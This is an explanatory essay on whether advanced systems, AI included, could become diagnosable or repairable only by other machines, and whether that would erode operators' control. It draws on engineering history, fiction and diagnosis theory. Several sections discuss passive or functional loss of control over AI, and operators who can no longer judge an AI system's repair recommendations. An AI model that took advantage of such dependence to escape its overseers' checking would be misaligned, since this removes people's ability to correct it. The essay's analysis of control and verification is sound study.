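# Whether Advanced Systems Can Become Repairable Only by Other Advanced Systems, and What That Means for Human Control

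## What would it mean for a system to be beyond human repair?

The repair claim is the view that some systems have become, or will become, so complex that only other advanced systems can diagnose or repair them. Its proponents usually also argue that if the operator of such a system (the person or organisation that runs it and answers for what it does) needs machines to repair it, the operator loses some control over it. This worry is older than the electronic computer. How far it is justified depends on what counts as repair, and an ordinary service call illustrates most of the important distinctions.

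Suppose a supermarket till goes dead. A technician runs the till's built-in test, which points to the main circuit board. She replaces the board without knowing which component on it has failed. Manufacturers design equipment this way so that someone without deep knowledge of the product can get it working again. The old board goes either in the bin or to a workshop, where someone with a test bench may find the failed component.

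### Diagnosis, repair and the ways round them

Diagnosis means finding which part, change or cause produced a fault. Repair means changing a system so that the fault no longer occurs. Replacement means swapping a faulty part, or the whole system, for a working one without finding the fault inside it. Suppose a technician traces a fault in a shop's till to a circuit board and replaces the board. The shop manager would say the till has been repaired, but the workshop that receives the old board would say no repair has been done yet, because that board is still faulty.

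How far down people look when they repair a system is partly a matter of choice. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) describes a system as a set of components, each of which is itself a system, down to a level that people treat as "atomic" because they either cannot discern any structure inside the component or are not interested in it. The technician who replaces a whole board stops there because she has no need to go further, whereas the claim that a system is beyond human repair is about people who stop because they cannot see further. The two cases look much the same from outside. When a trade has replaced boards for thirty years, there is little evidence of whether its members could have repaired them.

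The same paper distinguishes a failure, in which the service goes wrong, from the error behind it (a wrong internal state) and from the fault, which is the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of the error. By this definition, even a root cause, the original fault from which the visible symptoms follow, is what somebody has judged to be the cause.

Rollback and shutdown need even less understanding than replacement. Rollback returns a system to an earlier version that worked. Mace (2020), in *Generic mitigations*, recommends it to people who run online services because they can use it before they fully understand an outage, which lets them stop the harm first and investigate afterwards. She thinks they still need to know what kind of failure they are facing. If a new software release is causing errors on one server, and the team only steers traffic away from that server, the same errors appear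 half an hour later when the next server takes the release. Shutdown is the deliberate halting of a service by someone with the authority to halt it. It needs no diagnosis, but it does need a working switch and a willingness to go without the service.

People can also diagnose a fault without being able to repair it. In November 2023 the Voyager 1 spacecraft, more than 24 billion kilometres away, stopped sending readable data. Engineers commanded one of its computers to send back a copy of its memory, found that about 3% of it was corrupt, and traced the problem to a single chip (NASA, 2024). They could not repair the chip, so they divided the software it had held into sections, stored them in other parts of the memory and corrected every reference to the old location. On 20 April 2024, after the signal's 45-hour round trip, they saw that the first relocation had worked. They never established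 for certain why the chip failed. A particle from space might have hit it, or it might have worn out after 46 years. But identifying the chip was enough to let them restore communication with the spacecraft.

The operator of an AI system has the same options. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI model as a computer program, often produced by automatic learning from data, that takes in inputs and generates outputs. A model's weights are the numbers, set in training rather than written by hand, that determine how it behaves. The glossary defines an AI agent as an AI model that uses tools such as a command line or a browser to carry out a task over many steps, with little or no human oversight, and that may hand parts of the task to other agents. When a model misbehaves, its operator can restore earlier weights, replace the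 model or switch it off. None of these requires anyone to know which weights produced the behaviour.

### Five strengths of the claim

"People cannot repair it" can mean at least five things:

1. No single person can repair the system.
2. No team can repair it without tools.
3. No team can repair it without AI tools.
4. No team can repair it in the time available.
5. No team of people ever could, given any amount of time and any tools that leave the judgement to them.

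Repairing a complex system commonly takes more than one person. Voyager needed a team, and so does any large piece of software. Teams also routinely need tools, since nobody can find a dead memory chip by looking at it, especially on a distant spacecraft. People have needed machines to work on machines for decades. In 2004, Avižienis and colleagues noted that computing systems had grown so complex that people needed hardware and software tools to design and build them at an acceptable cost and within an acceptable time. They added that the tools must themselves be dependable, which takes further tools, "and so on".

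Needing AI tools in particular to repair systems would be new, at least as a general condition of engineering. Whether it would be more than the next step in a long history of relying on tools depends on what the AI tools return to the people using them.

Lack of time is a mixed case. Teams often roll software back because they cannot find a fault while customers wait, but nobody concludes that the software is beyond human repair, because the team finds the fault the next morning. A system that had to be repaired before people could ever find the fault would be a new problem. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) makes this kind of argument about systems that keep learning while they run. A manager who reviews such a system once a day can recognise what it has become but cannot control it in real time. The argument is persuasive, but it assumes that the operator lets the system keep changing. An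 operator who can freeze the system, or restore last week's version, can take a week to repair it. The time available therefore matters for every other item on the list, since a team might manage without AI in three months but be helpless without it in ten minutes.

The strongest claim is that no human team could ever repair the system. This resembles Paul Humphreys's notion of essential epistemic opacity, which Durán and Formanek (2018) discuss in *Grounds for trust*. A process is essentially opaque to a person if that person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all the elements of the process that bear on whether its result is justified. According to Durán and Formanek, the person would need access to every step and the ability to check every step in a finite time with a finite mind. By that standard, most computation in science is already opaque to human beings.

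A system can be repairable even if no one can retrace everything it has computed. The Voyager team worked from one memory readout and a good idea of what should have been in it, without retracing everything the computer had calculated since 1977. Repair requires tracing a symptom to its cause, which usually involves a tiny part of the whole computation. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) points out that Humphreys's "impossible" is practical rather than logical, since it depends on someone's limited time, money and computing power, and what is opaque to one person may be plain to another. On that reading, the claim that no team could ever repair a system often reduces to the claim that no team has yet had the resources. Establishing the stronger claim would require an argument from principle, because a failed repair does not rule out that a better attempt would succeed.

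### Checking a tool and accepting a judgement

A need for AI tools covers two different situations. In the first, an engineer uses an AI model to search ten thousand lines of logs and learns that a setting changed at 3.14 a.m., a minute before the errors began. She might never have found the line herself, but she can check it by opening the file, reversing the change and watching what happens, much like the technician with the built-in test. In the second, the model produces a diagnosis that the fault arises from an interaction among several hundred components, along with a set of recommended adjustments, and no one on the staff can tell whether the diagnosis is correct. They can only accept or refuse it. A need for AI tools would be an extension of ordinary tool use if it only ever led to the first situation, but the second would be something new.

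People have to accept a model's answer as a judgement when those present lack the skill or time to test it. This depends on the particular answer and not on the kind of tool, so the same model can give both answers they can test and answers they can't within an hour. A night shift with five minutes would have to accept an answer that a specialist could verify in an afternoon.

Durán and Formanek argue that researchers can be justified in believing a computation they could never check step by step, provided they have grounds for thinking the process is reliable. They name four such grounds: verification and validation, tests of whether results hold up when assumptions vary, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. This seems right, and people rely on laboratory tests and weather forecasts in much the same way. But these are grounds for trusting the process in general, and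 they give an operator little help in spotting a particular faulty repair. Asking a second AI system to review the first helps only to the extent that their errors are not correlated, meaning that the two don't tend to make mistakes on the same cases.

### What control means

Control here means being able to notice a fault, decide what to do about it and have it done. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define it similarly in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They hold that this requires, among other things, a working loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention. The loop also has to run fast enough, since a thermostat that measures the temperature once a year will not keep a room warm.

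"Have it done" is deliberately weaker than "do it". Chin and colleagues describe a lorry driver who neither designed nor built his brakes. He can only check them, use them and report them to maintenance when they stop working, but he is still in control of the lorry. Nearly everyone has long relied on equipment they cannot repair, so that inability is not in itself a loss of control.

The repair argument concerns functional loss of control, in which an operator keeps the formal right to intervene but loses the understanding or the means needed to do so. It does not depend on the more dramatic sense of the term. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), loss of control means AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining it extremely costly or impossible, and experts disagree about how likely that is. Functional loss of control most closely resembles "passive" loss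 of control, a category that *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) takes from the International AI Safety Report. Passive loss of control can occur without any system resisting people, when they delegate important decisions out of competitive pressure or trust and those decisions grow so complex or opaque that oversight stops being practical.

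### The argument in four premises

With the terms fixed, the argument runs:

1. Some systems outgrow human diagnosis.
2. Other systems can diagnose them.
3. Operators come to need those other systems.
4. This need reduces the operators' control.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one step in a longer chain of this sort does not automatically support the whole chain. The warning applies here too, because the observations that bear on each premise are quite different.

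The premise that systems outgrow human diagnosis needs cases in which competent people with records, tools and time looked for a cause and did not find it. Investigations that found a root cause in a very complex system count against it. Even when a search fails, it is hard to tell whether the system exceeded human ability or was badly kept. Durán and Formanek report Julian Newman's view that opacity is a symptom of poor software engineering and that well-built modular software does not suffer from it. They answer that good engineering produces opacity too, because it hides lower-level detail from the people who build on top. Both can be true of the same program, so the fact that engineers could not explain a failure does not show which kind of opacity was responsible.

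Whether other systems can do the diagnosing is easier to test. Engineers can plant faults whose causes they know and count how often people and machines find them. The weakness of this test is that planted faults may be tidier than real ones. Avižienis and colleagues call this issue coverage, which is roughly how well the test situations represent those the system will meet in use. *Agentic AI for autonomous anomaly management in complex systems* (2025) argues that AI agents could surpass people at finding and handling anomalies, but it relies on a narrative review of the literature rather than a test of this kind. It also acknowledges that current practice still depends heavily on human decisions.

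If no person can diagnose a system, it is unclear who could confirm that a machine's diagnosis is correct. Applying the fix and seeing whether the trouble stops tests the repair, but doesn't settle whether the diagnosis was right. Avižienis and colleagues note that a system that compensates for its faults can conceal a gradual, eventually fatal loss of its spare capacity. A fix that only hides a symptom could do the same.

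Figures on how many firms have adopted AI repair tools are weak evidence of whether operators come to depend on them. Avižienis and colleagues define one system's dependence on another as the extent to which the other's dependability affects, or would affect, its own. That suggests testing for dependence directly, by removing the repair system for a week and measuring how much longer faults last. Operators can also become dependent on AI for repairs that are within human ability. Chin and colleagues list two ways this can happen: people lose skills after long use of AI assistance, and organisations cut staff on the false assumption that AI can replace them. An operator that has dismissed its maintenance team needs the AI system even if the team could have made the repairs. In that case the first premise is false, but the last two may still be true.

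The conclusion depends on the premise about control, and the lorry driver is a counterexample to any version of that premise in which need alone is enough for people to lose control. Sienicki and Sienicki make a similar point about delegation in general: people who delegate may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the delegate, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. Evidence of lost control would have to come from the repair loop itself, in the form of faults that operators did not notice, choices they could not assess, or orders that nobody could carry out. A record of approvals is not enough, because operators who approve every recommendation may have an excellent repair system or may no longer be able to judge it. A better test would mix wrong diagnoses with correct ones and count how many of the wrong ones the operators catch.

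## Who first argued that people would lose the ability to repair their machines?

People worried in print about depending on machines by 1863, before they worried about being unable to repair them. A 1909 short story describes a whole society left with a broken machine and nobody to mend it, and by 1972 a computer scientist was claiming that some large programs had already become too obscure to change.

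The writers who developed the idea offer three explanations of why people might be unable to repair a machine, and they often run them together:

- People once had the skill and have lost it.
- The knowledge still exists, but so many people hold a piece of it that nobody can put the pieces together.
- The machine exceeds what people are able to understand.

Each explanation calls for a different remedy. A society that has lost a skill can train people in it again, provided someone kept the manuals. An operator whose specialists each know one part of a machine can have them work together. Neither remedy would help with a machine that exceeded human ability. Only such a machine would support the strong form of the repair claim, that no human team could ever do the job.

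Some of the best-known versions of this argument are satire or fiction. They illustrate the idea but are not evidence of how real machines fail.

### Mechanics who are also servants

In June 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler sent a letter titled *Darwin among the Machines* to the *Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, and signed it "Cellarius". He described machines as a new kingdom of life that was developing far faster than plants or animals ever had. He predicted that people would eventually become to machines what horses and dogs are to people.

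Butler also wrote that physicians "thoroughly acquainted with their constitutions" would promptly attend to any of these superior machines that broke down. The physicians are human, because Butler lists repair among the services that machines will need from people, along with feeding them and disposing of their dead. People in Butler's future are therefore subject to the machines even though they understand them thoroughly and can repair all of them.

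Butler's people have lost the ability to do without machines. He calls on them to destroy every machine immediately, and adds that if they find this impossible, their servitude has already begun. His mechanics can repair everything but control very little, while the lorry driver controls his lorry even though he cannot repair its brakes. If both cases are coherent, skill at repair is neither necessary nor sufficient for control, and anyone who argues from lost repair to lost control has to explain how the two are connected.

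Nine years later, in *Erewhon*, Butler put a longer version into an imaginary treatise called "The Book of the Machines". The treatise estimates that people without machines would be extinct in six weeks, except for a few wretched survivors who would sink below the level of monkeys within a year or two. It therefore rejects the letter's call to destroy all machines and proposes destroying only those that people can spare.

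The 1863 letter's one reassurance is that Butler expects machines to treat people kindly, because they will depend on people for repair as much as people depend on machines. He allows that this could change if machines learned to reproduce, and remarks that machinery already helps to make machinery. He doesn't ask what would happen if machines also learned to repair one another, but by his own reasoning people would then have lost most of their power over them.

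### Who mends the Mending Apparatus?

The missing step appears in Forster's (1909) story *The Machine Stops*, in which people live in separate underground rooms and a single worldwide Machine supplies their air, food, music, beds and conversation. A part of the Machine called the Mending Apparatus does the repairs, and a committee receives complaints.

The trouble starts with gasping noises in the recorded music. Vashti, a lecturer, complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which promises to fix them shortly. When she threatens to complain to the Central Committee, she learns that it accepts complaints only through the first committee. Nobody fixes the music, and she eventually comes to think of the gasps as part of the tune. Other people get used to mouldy artificial fruit and stinking bath water in the same way. Then beds stop arriving all over the world, which nobody can get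 used to, and the committee admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs repair. A popular lecturer urges everyone to wait patiently for it to recover. Eventually the communication system fails without warning, and then the light and air fail too.

Forster explains this helplessness before the breakdown begins. In *The Machine Stops*, the "master brains" behind the Machine have died, leaving full directions, and each of their successors has mastered only a portion. The better a man knows his own duties, the less he understands his neighbour's. Skill has been lost and knowledge divided, but the Machine is not beyond human ability, since people created it and the directions survive. Forster never says outright that the Apparatus cannot be mended, and at one point rumours circulate that it almost has been. The authorities have the right remedy in mind when they try, late on, to spread the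 knowledge, but the attempt is absurd, with the inhabitants of Sumatra asked to study the workings of a power station in France.

The story's institutions do as much damage as its technology. People notice every fault, so the first part of the control loop works, but committees pass their complaints back and forth and nobody has the job of deciding anything. People also have no alternative left, because the authorities abolished the respirators used for visiting the earth's surface before the troubles began. In the final panic, people scream for respirators in the tunnels.

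Forster added to the argument that a machine that repairs other machines can also break, and then somebody or something has to repair it. Avižienis and colleagues later made the same point about engineering tools. In a real workshop, this regress usually ends with a person who can repair the last tool. Forster imagined a world in which that person had died and nobody had taken over the whole job.

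The political theorist Langdon Winner described something similar in real societies in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He argued that the parts of a technological society have become so interconnected that nobody understands the whole. In his view, people cannot adequately explain the man-made things they deal with every day, and they take it on faith that the components usually work, that other specialists know what they are doing, and that everything fits together reasonably well. *Incomprehensible Computer Systems* (Rosenberg, 1980) opens with a long passage from Winner's book.

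In the arrangement Winner describes, knowledge is divided among specialists but no skill has been lost, and maintenance can still be excellent. People may be right to trust the specialists' competence. The danger arises when a fault involves several specialities and no one can assemble the people who understand it. Winner's description makes such a failure easy to imagine, but we would need a record of actual breakdowns to know how often specialists fail to combine their knowledge.

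### Understanding that comes too late

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, was the first to make the argument carefully about computers. He thought Butler's fears had become more serious because the machines Butler knew supplied only power, while the new ones did some thinking and communicating. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) granted that people may in principle eventually be able to understand any machine they build. But he argued that this might take until years or generations after the machine had finished its task, when it would be too late for their criticism to be useful.

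Wiener compares the people in charge to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles and motor nerves may be sound but who cannot stand up because he cannot sense what position he is in. Similarly, an operator may have a working off switch but not know until too late that he should use it. Wiener also discusses the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which a boy makes a broom carry water and cannot stop it. He points out that even if the right charm were in the master's library, the boy might drown before he found it.

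In these cases the machine does what its makers set it to do, but their instructions turn out to express poorly what they wanted. People could correct it if they had the information in time. This corresponds to a team that cannot repair a system in the time available. Wiener never makes the stronger claim that no team ever could, and he expected that the brain would long remain better than the machine at some level of reasoning.

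His examples vary in quality. In one, a bottle factory is programmed for maximum output, and its owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. But machines work on a much shorter time scale than six months, and a clerk could have handwritten the stock report the owner needed.

IBM had developed machines that played checkers and learned from past games. Wiener writes that the machine stopped from time to time to calculate which weighting of a fixed list of factors, such as the value and mobility of the pieces, best matched the games that had been won. After 10 to 20 hours, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that such machines escape from the "completely effective control" of their makers.

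Yet a few lines later, Wiener diagnoses a fault in the machines, which were clumsy in the endgame. He attributes this to their use of the same strategy at every stage, which stops being suitable once few pieces remain, and suggests a separate search for the best policy at that point. His own example therefore shows that a machine can do a task better than its programmer while people can still work out what is wrong with it and how to fix it.

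He does identify a more lasting problem, which is that automatic programming leaves both designer and operator without an effective understanding of many of the steps by which the machine reaches its conclusions. He advises that if people will be unable to interfere once the machine is running, they should be quite sure before switching it on that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

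### Programs that outlive their programmers

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972) that Wiener's prediction had come true. He was referring to the enormous programs on which governments and armed forces relied, such as those that selected targets in Vietnam. Teams of programmers built these programs over many years. By the time anyone used them, most of the original programmers had left or moved on to other work, and no single person or small team could understand how the programs worked internally.

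Weizenbaum concluded that organisations were making decisions by rules that no one knew explicitly, and that these rules had become "immune to change", because someone who alters a system without understanding it in detail is very likely to stop it working altogether. He thought that some operating systems, the programs that manage a computer's other programs, had already reached this point. In his view, nobody liked these systems or could substantially change them, but too many people depended on them for anyone to get rid of them.

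Weizenbaum quotes Wiener at length as having foretold all this, but the two men describe different problems. Wiener is concerned with a machine that acts too fast for its makers to keep up. Weizenbaum describes programmers who write a system over many years and then leave, so that knowledge of it is divided and lost. This would happen even if the finished program ran no faster than a person could work. Better records, or a rule that some of the programmers must stay, would help considerably with Weizenbaum's problem but not with Wiener's, in which people learn of a danger too late to avoid it.

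The essay offers little evidence. Weizenbaum reports no attempt to repair one of these systems. The only disaster he dates is the loss of 117 high-altitude weather balloons on 11 September 1971, which he attributes to a programming error. The loss shows that a small mistake can do a lot of damage, but somebody had evidently identified the mistake, so it does little to support the claim that people can no longer diagnose faults in such systems.

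Weizenbaum (1975) is more persuasive on how programs get into this state. He describes programmers who build large systems without a plan and keep adding features. When a function fails unexpectedly, they may patch it so that the visible trouble disappears. Because they have no theory of the whole system, they can learn how one part affects another only piecemeal and by experiment, and the system becomes less stable as it grows.

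This is repair with very little diagnosis. The patch looks like a success because the symptom stops, but the next programmer inherits both the patch and the original cause. Over the years, such patches make the system harder to repair. Even so, patient people can learn a lot by working "piecemeal and by experiment", though slowly. The passage explains why nobody has understood the system without showing that nobody could.

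Weizenbaum did not blame size alone. He contrasted the military patchworks with two large programs of the time, Dendral for chemistry and Mathlab for mathematics, which both rested on explicit theories. Program errors aside, a user who thinks Mathlab has given a wrong answer is disagreeing with a specific piece of mathematics that he can look up, whereas users of a patchwork have no comparable theory to consult.

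Weizenbaum also describes the effect on control, in terms close to functional loss of control. Policy makers, he says, still believe that they ask and answer the questions, but in practice they have handed the decisions to a technology they do not understand. In his account, nobody is responsible for the machine's output, because the system has no author whose judgement anyone could dispute. He does not propose that another machine should do the repairs. IBM proposed that later, when it forecast computers that would manage themselves.

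### Trust and partial understanding

In her MIT master's thesis, which Weizenbaum supervised, Rosenberg set out to define "incomprehensible" precisely. She argues that whether a system is incomprehensible depends on who is using it and for what. An airline reservation system may be clear to the clerks who use it every day but impenetrable to the analysts who have to modify it. On this view, a claim that nobody understands a system is incomplete until it specifies what the understanding is for. She quotes Weizenbaum's remark in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that there is no total understanding and no absolutely reliable test of it, so no system could meet a demand for complete understanding.

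Rosenberg's main argument is that people who cannot follow how a system reached its output must either redo the work or trust the result, and redoing it is rarely practical. She quotes John Kemeny, president of Dartmouth College, who observed that a salaried man cannot reasonably spend a week doing by hand what a computer does in five minutes. Rosenberg replies that for vital decisions, such as those in military command, unjustified dependence on the output is not acceptable either. Her argument omits a third option, which is to check the answer without redoing the work.

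According to Rosenberg, when the source of a fault can't be found, or changing the system would cost too much, users can either abandon the system or adapt to its quirks, and all too often they depend on it too heavily to abandon it. Vashti adapts to the faults in her music in the same way. This pattern also suggests that dependence could be observed outside fiction by looking for workarounds that have lasted so long that people no longer report the faults behind them.

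Rosenberg shares Weizenbaum's doubts about modifying such systems. She says the designers of the federal social security system did not build it to survive changes, and suggests that the operators of any system like this should probably leave it alone once it is running. She concedes that this advice is not much help, because they may have to change the system anyway.

She has no better evidence than he does of how widespread the problem was. She reports that a vice-president of the computer manufacturer Burroughs considered incomprehensibility the most serious problem facing the industry, but her footnote for this reads only "Hearsay".

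Rosenberg's thesis is less gloomy than its title. She writes that some applications are too large for anyone to understand usefully in detail. This comes close to saying that they exceed human ability, but it leaves room for a less detailed understanding. Her example is MACSYMA, a very large program for solving problems in calculus. Its users give up on following the code and rely on their knowledge of the mathematics to understand what the program is meant to do and to recognise a wrong answer. Samuel Arbesman is similarly hopeful in *Overcomplicated* (2016), where he argues that partial understanding of a complex technology can be enough.

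Whether a theory of what a program should do is enough depends, as Rosenberg's own definition implies, on what people need to do. She warns that such a theory may make an error obvious without showing how to prevent the next one. A mathematician, for example, can see that MACSYMA has computed an integral incorrectly and have no idea which line of code to change. Preventing the next error requires changing the code, which may be so obscure that a correction makes the program less reliable.

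## Is there a reason in principle why repair should be harder than building?

Weizenbaum and Rosenberg mostly blamed the state of their programs on the way people had written them. A well-known remark by the computer scientist Brian Kernighan suggests a more general difficulty. In *The Elements of Programming Style*, written with P. J. Plauger, he says debugging is "twice as hard as writing a program in the first place" and asks how programmers who write a program as cleverly as they can will ever debug it. Linus Åkesson's essay *Kernighan's lever* quotes the passage from the book's second edition, which the computer scientist Alex Groce dates to 1978, four years after the first.

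### Building at the limit of one's skill

Suppose that building a system takes a certain amount of skill, d, and that repairing it takes k times as much. Someone with skill s can build the system if d is at most s, but can repair it only if k × d is at most s, or equivalently, if d is at most s/k. When k is 1 or less, builders can repair everything they can build. When k is above 1, they cannot repair the systems they build whose d is greater than s/k, which include any system that took all their skill to build. If k is 2, for example, they can repair only systems that took half their skill or less to build.

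The same condition applies to machines. An AI system that writes the most difficult program it can will be unable to repair it, and so will a second AI system of equal skill. The repair would take a system with twice the skill. But if operators had such a system, they would presumably use it to build things too, and its most difficult programs would need a repairer with four times the original skill. This is a problem for anyone who uses Kernighan's remark to support the repair claim, because if k is fixed above 1, neither people nor machines can repair the most advanced systems of the day, and machines can repair only systems well below their own limit.

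Builders can avoid the problem by building below their limit. The value of d depends on the system, not on who built it, so an operator could ask a very capable machine for a program simple enough for the operator's own staff to repair. The operator would give up whatever a more difficult program could have offered.

### Is k a constant?

The argument depends on reading "twice as hard" as "needs twice the skill". If the phrase means "takes twice as long", a programmer who spent a month writing a program can debug it in two months. In a blunter version that circulates online, the programmer is "by definition" not smart enough to debug the code. Åkesson doubts that Kernighan wrote that version, and its conclusion follows only if "twice as hard" refers to skill.

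In *Kernighan's lever*, Åkesson also objects to treating the remark as a warning against clever code. He thinks this wrongly assumes that cleverness is fixed, when programmers easily use techniques that would have baffled them when they were younger. Since s grows with practice, an author may be able to debug a program in June that was too hard in January. This reply is fair, but it is less reassuring if the author uses the extra skill to write even harder programs.

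k probably varies between faults, too. A programmer who mistypes a number in a program that took a year to write may find the mistake in a minute, which puts k far below 1. A fault that appears only when two processes reach the same record at the same instant could take longer to find than the program took to write. Weizenbaum's contrast between military patchworks and Mathlab suggests that k also depends on how the builders worked. k is therefore better treated as a description of a particular system, fault and set of tools than as a law about repair.

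### Diagnosis as a search

There is still reason to expect k to exceed 1 in many cases, because a builder needs only one arrangement of parts that works, whereas a repairer has to search through all the ways it might have failed. Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, and de Kleer and Williams (1987), in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, independently worked out what this search involves.

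Both start from a description of a system: its parts, how they connect, and what each does when it works properly. If the system's behaviour contradicts this description, at least one part must be faulty. Reiter defines a diagnosis as a set of parts whose failure would remove the contradiction, with no unnecessary parts included.

Both papers use a circuit with three multipliers (M1, M2 and M3) and two adders (A1 and A2). In de Kleer and Williams's version, the inputs are A = 3, B = 2, C = 2, D = 3 and E = 3.

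| Part | What it computes | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | X = A × C | 6 |
| M2 | Y = B × D | 6 |
| M3 | Z = C × E | 6 |
| A1 | F = X + Y | 12 |
| A2 | G = Y + Z | 12 |

A technician measures the two outputs and finds that F is 10 and G is 12. F should have been 12. That prediction assumed that M1, M2 and A1 were all working, so at least one of them must be faulty. De Kleer and Williams call such a set of parts a conflict.

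The correct value of G leads to another conflict. Suppose M1 and A1 are working. Then X is 6, and since F is 10, Y must be 4. If M3 is working too, Z is 6, and a working A2 would add 4 and 6 to give 10. But G is 12, so M1, A1, M3 and A2 cannot all be working either.

Any diagnosis has to include at least one part from each conflict. M1 and A1 belong to both, so either could be the only faulty part. M2 belongs only to the conflict over F, so it needs a partner from the other. That leaves four diagnoses:

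- M1 is faulty and gives 4 instead of 6.
- A1 is faulty and adds 6 and 6 to get 10.
- M2 and M3 are both faulty, giving 4 and 8, which happen to add up to 12 at G.
- M2 and A2 are both faulty: M2 gives 4, and A2 adds 4 and 6 to get 12.

Each of the five parts may be working or faulty, so before any measurements there were 2⁵ = 32 possible sets of faulty parts. The two measurements rule out only five of them. Most of the other 27 are one of the four diagnoses plus extra faulty parts, which is why both papers concentrate on the diagnoses without extras. A system with n parts has 2ⁿ possible sets, so 40 parts allow more than a trillion.

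Diagnosis is usually easier than those numbers make it look. Parts tend to fail independently, so Reiter considers a single fault more likely than several at once. A technician who assumes a single fault has only n suspects, and in the circuit that assumption leaves M1 and A1. Measuring X would distinguish them, since a value of 4 would show that M1 is faulty, while a value of 6 would leave A1 as the only single-fault explanation.

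De Kleer and Williams compare the number of measurements needed to find a fault to the number of steps in a binary search. Their program picks each measurement to leave as little uncertainty as possible on average. If every measurement halved the remaining possibilities, a technician could narrow 32 to one in five measurements, and a trillion to one in about 40. Real measurements rarely divide the possibilities so neatly. Working out the best sequence in advance takes too much computation, so the program considers only the next measurement.

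The method assumes that each part affects only a few others, as circuit designers usually arrange, that the design is correct, and that faults don't come and go. A programmer whose program has never done what its users wanted may have no correct description to compare it with, because the only full description is the faulty program itself.

### Finding a fault without understanding the system

Some searches for a fault need no description. Suppose a program worked last month, fails today, and has undergone 1,000 changes in between. A programmer can test the version halfway through. If it works, the faulty change is among the later 500, and if it fails, among the earlier 500. Each test halves the number of changes left to check. Ten halvings reduce 1,024 changes to one, so about ten tests are enough to find the change that introduced the fault.

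This is called bisection, and Git, a widely used program for storing the saved versions of a software project, has a command for it. In an example from Git's documentation, searching 10,928 revisions of the Linux operating system takes roughly 14 steps. The person running the search only has to say whether each version tested is good or bad, and a short script can do that instead. Ingo Molnar, a Linux developer, reported using the command about once a day on average. Once he has found the change that caused the fault, he can undo it or read only a few lines instead of the whole system.

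Bisection works under four conditions:

- The programmer knows of an earlier version without the fault.
- A test reliably distinguishes good versions from bad ones.
- People can still build and run the versions in between.
- One change introduced the fault, and every later version has it.

When some versions will not run, bisection may narrow the search to several possible changes instead of one. It cannot work at all on a fault present from the start, because there is no good version to begin from. It would not have helped the Voyager engineers either, because their problem came from a failed chip, not a software change.

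Faults that come and go make bisection slower. If a fault shows up in one run out of ten, a bad version will pass a single test 90% of the time. The programmer needs 29 clean runs to bring the chance of missing the fault below 5%, so ten steps could take 290 runs. A computer can do that overnight. But if a fault appeared once and nobody can reproduce it, no number of runs is sure to be enough.

### Checking a repair that somebody else found

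Rosenberg left out the option of checking an answer without redoing the work, and that option exists for repairs too. Suppose a technician could not have worked out the four diagnoses herself but hears from a colleague or an AI model that M1 is faulty. She replaces M1, enters the same inputs and reads the outputs. If F is still 10, the advice was wrong or incomplete. If both outputs are 12, the repair has worked for those inputs.

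Reiter's theory explains why checking a diagnosis is so much easier than finding one. Checking a proposed set of faulty parts requires testing whether the observations are consistent with every other part working, then running one more test for each named part to see whether it could be left out. A diagnosis that names three parts in a system of 40 therefore takes four tests to check, while finding it may have required a search among a trillion sets. Each test can still be hard, but checking requires far fewer of them. So k may be large for finding a repair and small for checking it, and an operator who can only check repairs can still reject bad ones.

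However, a check finds only the faults that its tests expose. De Kleer and Williams point out that an inverter, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, will pass a test with an input of 0 even if it is faulty and always outputs 1. In their circuit, G can read 12 even if M2 and M3 are both faulty, because their errors can cancel. Large software has too many cases to test them all. According to Git's documentation, full testing would mean running every test on every configuration after every change, which soon becomes impossible. Twenty on/off settings allow more than a million configurations.

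Even a proof can miss a case. Reiter published a procedure for finding all the diagnoses of a system, with worked examples and a proof that it was correct. Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson then found that the procedure missed some diagnoses under certain conditions, and published a corrected version with a new proof. A computer that checked the original proof line by line might have caught the error.

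There is also a mathematical limit on checking repairs. The answer to a question about what programs do, such as "Will this program ever output a negative number?", may be yes for some programs and no for others. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, shows that no single procedure can answer such a question correctly for every program. So nobody can write a fault-checker that correctly determines, for every repaired program, whether the fault is gone for good.

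The theorem rules out only a single procedure that works for all programs. People can still prove things about a particular program, write programs in a style that makes them easy to check, or use a checker that sometimes returns "don't know". Reiter found a similar limit in his own theory of diagnosis. No procedure can compute the diagnoses of every system that can be described in the logic he used, but he noted that the problem is solvable for switching circuits and many other practical systems. He thought the general result was no reason to give up on a theory of diagnosis.

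Rice's theorem applies to AI models as well as human-written checkers, because both are programs. Neither can be a universal checker, so the theorem doesn't support the idea that advanced machines will succeed where people fail.

### Restarting without a diagnosis

In the early 2000s, a group at Stanford and Berkeley proposed recovery-oriented computing, which puts less effort into preventing failures and more into recovering from them quickly. *Toward Recovery-Oriented Computing* (Fox, 2002) describes faults and operator errors as facts to cope with rather than problems that engineers will one day solve.

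His argument rests on a standard formula. Availability, the fraction of time a system is working, equals the average time to failure divided by the sum of that time and the average time to recovery. A service that fails every 1,000 hours and takes ten hours to recover is available about 99% of the time. Cutting recovery to one hour raises this to about 99.9%, as would making failures ten times rarer. An operator can often restore the service quickly without knowing what went wrong.

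*Automatic Software Repair* (2018), a bibliography of research on the subject, calls restarting the simplest repair action, although a restart leaves the underlying fault in place and so is not a repair in the sense used here. *End-User Effects of Microreboots in Three-Tiered Internet Systems* explains that restarting works by discarding the program's temporary data, which may have become corrupted and caused the failure. Operators of AI models can similarly go back to earlier weights.

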